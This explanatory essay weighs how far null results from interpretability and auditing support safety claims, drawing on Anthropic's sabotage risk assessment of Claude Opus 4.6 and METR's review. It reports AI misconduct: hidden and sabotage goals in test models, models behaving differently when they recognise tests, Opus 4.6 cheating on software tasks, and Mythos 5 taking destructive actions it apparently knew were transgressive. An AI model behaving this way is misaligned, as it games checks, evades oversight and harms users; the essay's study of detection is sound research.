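Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might pursue dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, outside testing and several person-weeks of work by interpretability researchers, who study a model's internals. Anthropic found no evidence that the model pursues any dangerous goal consistently across situations.

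Anthropic's rough estimate is that the interpretability work was "likely, though not certain" to have caught such goals if they were active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think the work would probably have caught goals that were inactive in the contexts studied. If "likely" means a detectability of 0.7 to 0.9, a null result favours the absence of a broadly active goal by a factor of at most about 3 to 10. If the detectability of a narrower goal is 0.2, the factor is at most 1.25.

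Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models with planted traits. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had produced by giving a model special instructions. In another exercise, a human working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless models. Anthropic reported separately that the agent alone had found only one of the three.

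By Laplace's rule, 7 of 10 gives a limit of 3 to 1, and 3 of 3 gives a limit of 5 to 1. These figures mainly concern audits of behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive the internal investigations were by themselves. The planted traits were also in weaker models than Opus 4.6, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Anthropic had made extensive efforts to hide a trait in only one major exercise, an earlier one in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective.

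In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment. Its main concern was that the assessment might not be sensitive enough to detect them. Models can recognise artificial test scenarios and may behave differently in them, and METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, it counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not used identical procedures for the two.

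The internal investigations found no dangerous goal, which gives moderate support to the claim that none was active in the situations studied. They do not rule out such a goal in other situations. Anthropic compares its position to that of neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person by studying the brain. It therefore does not rely on these investigations alone, but also on the model's training, limited abilities and similarity to earlier models.

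### Whether null results can support a judgement of safety

A null result with good controls can change what a reasonable person believes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous trait. A null result that favours absence by 10 to 1 lowers this to about 1%. One that favours absence by 2 to 1 lowers it only to about 5%, so how many planted traits a method finds matters in practice.

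Null results can also lead to testable explanations. After Tang and colleagues failed to find a record of all the boxes, they studied how the model handles each change. They found that when a text removes an object from a box, the model tags the object in a way that suppresses its name generally, not just for that box. This explanation predicted particular mistakes, which the model then made. Similar internal methods have also found worrying signs in models where nobody planted them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. Because such methods can produce positive findings, a null result from them could mean that the representation is absent.

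Safety judgements require much stronger evidence, however. To lower the probability that a trait is present from 10% to 1 in 1,000, a null result would have to be 111 times as likely if the trait were absent as if it were present. Even if learned traits were as easy to find as planted ones, a method would have to find 109 planted traits in a row to reach that ratio under Laplace's rule.

A more realistic way to reach such a ratio is to combine methods whose misses are unrelated. If null results from two such methods each favour absence by 10 to 1, together they favour it by 100 to 1. But the misses may well share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous trait, if present, is inactive in every situation that researchers test. If it is inactive, all methods that depend on those situations will miss it, so their combined null results cannot favour absence by more than 20 to 1,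 however many methods are used. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would create this problem.

This is why evidence from outside the tests matters so much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own actions was very low, and was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.
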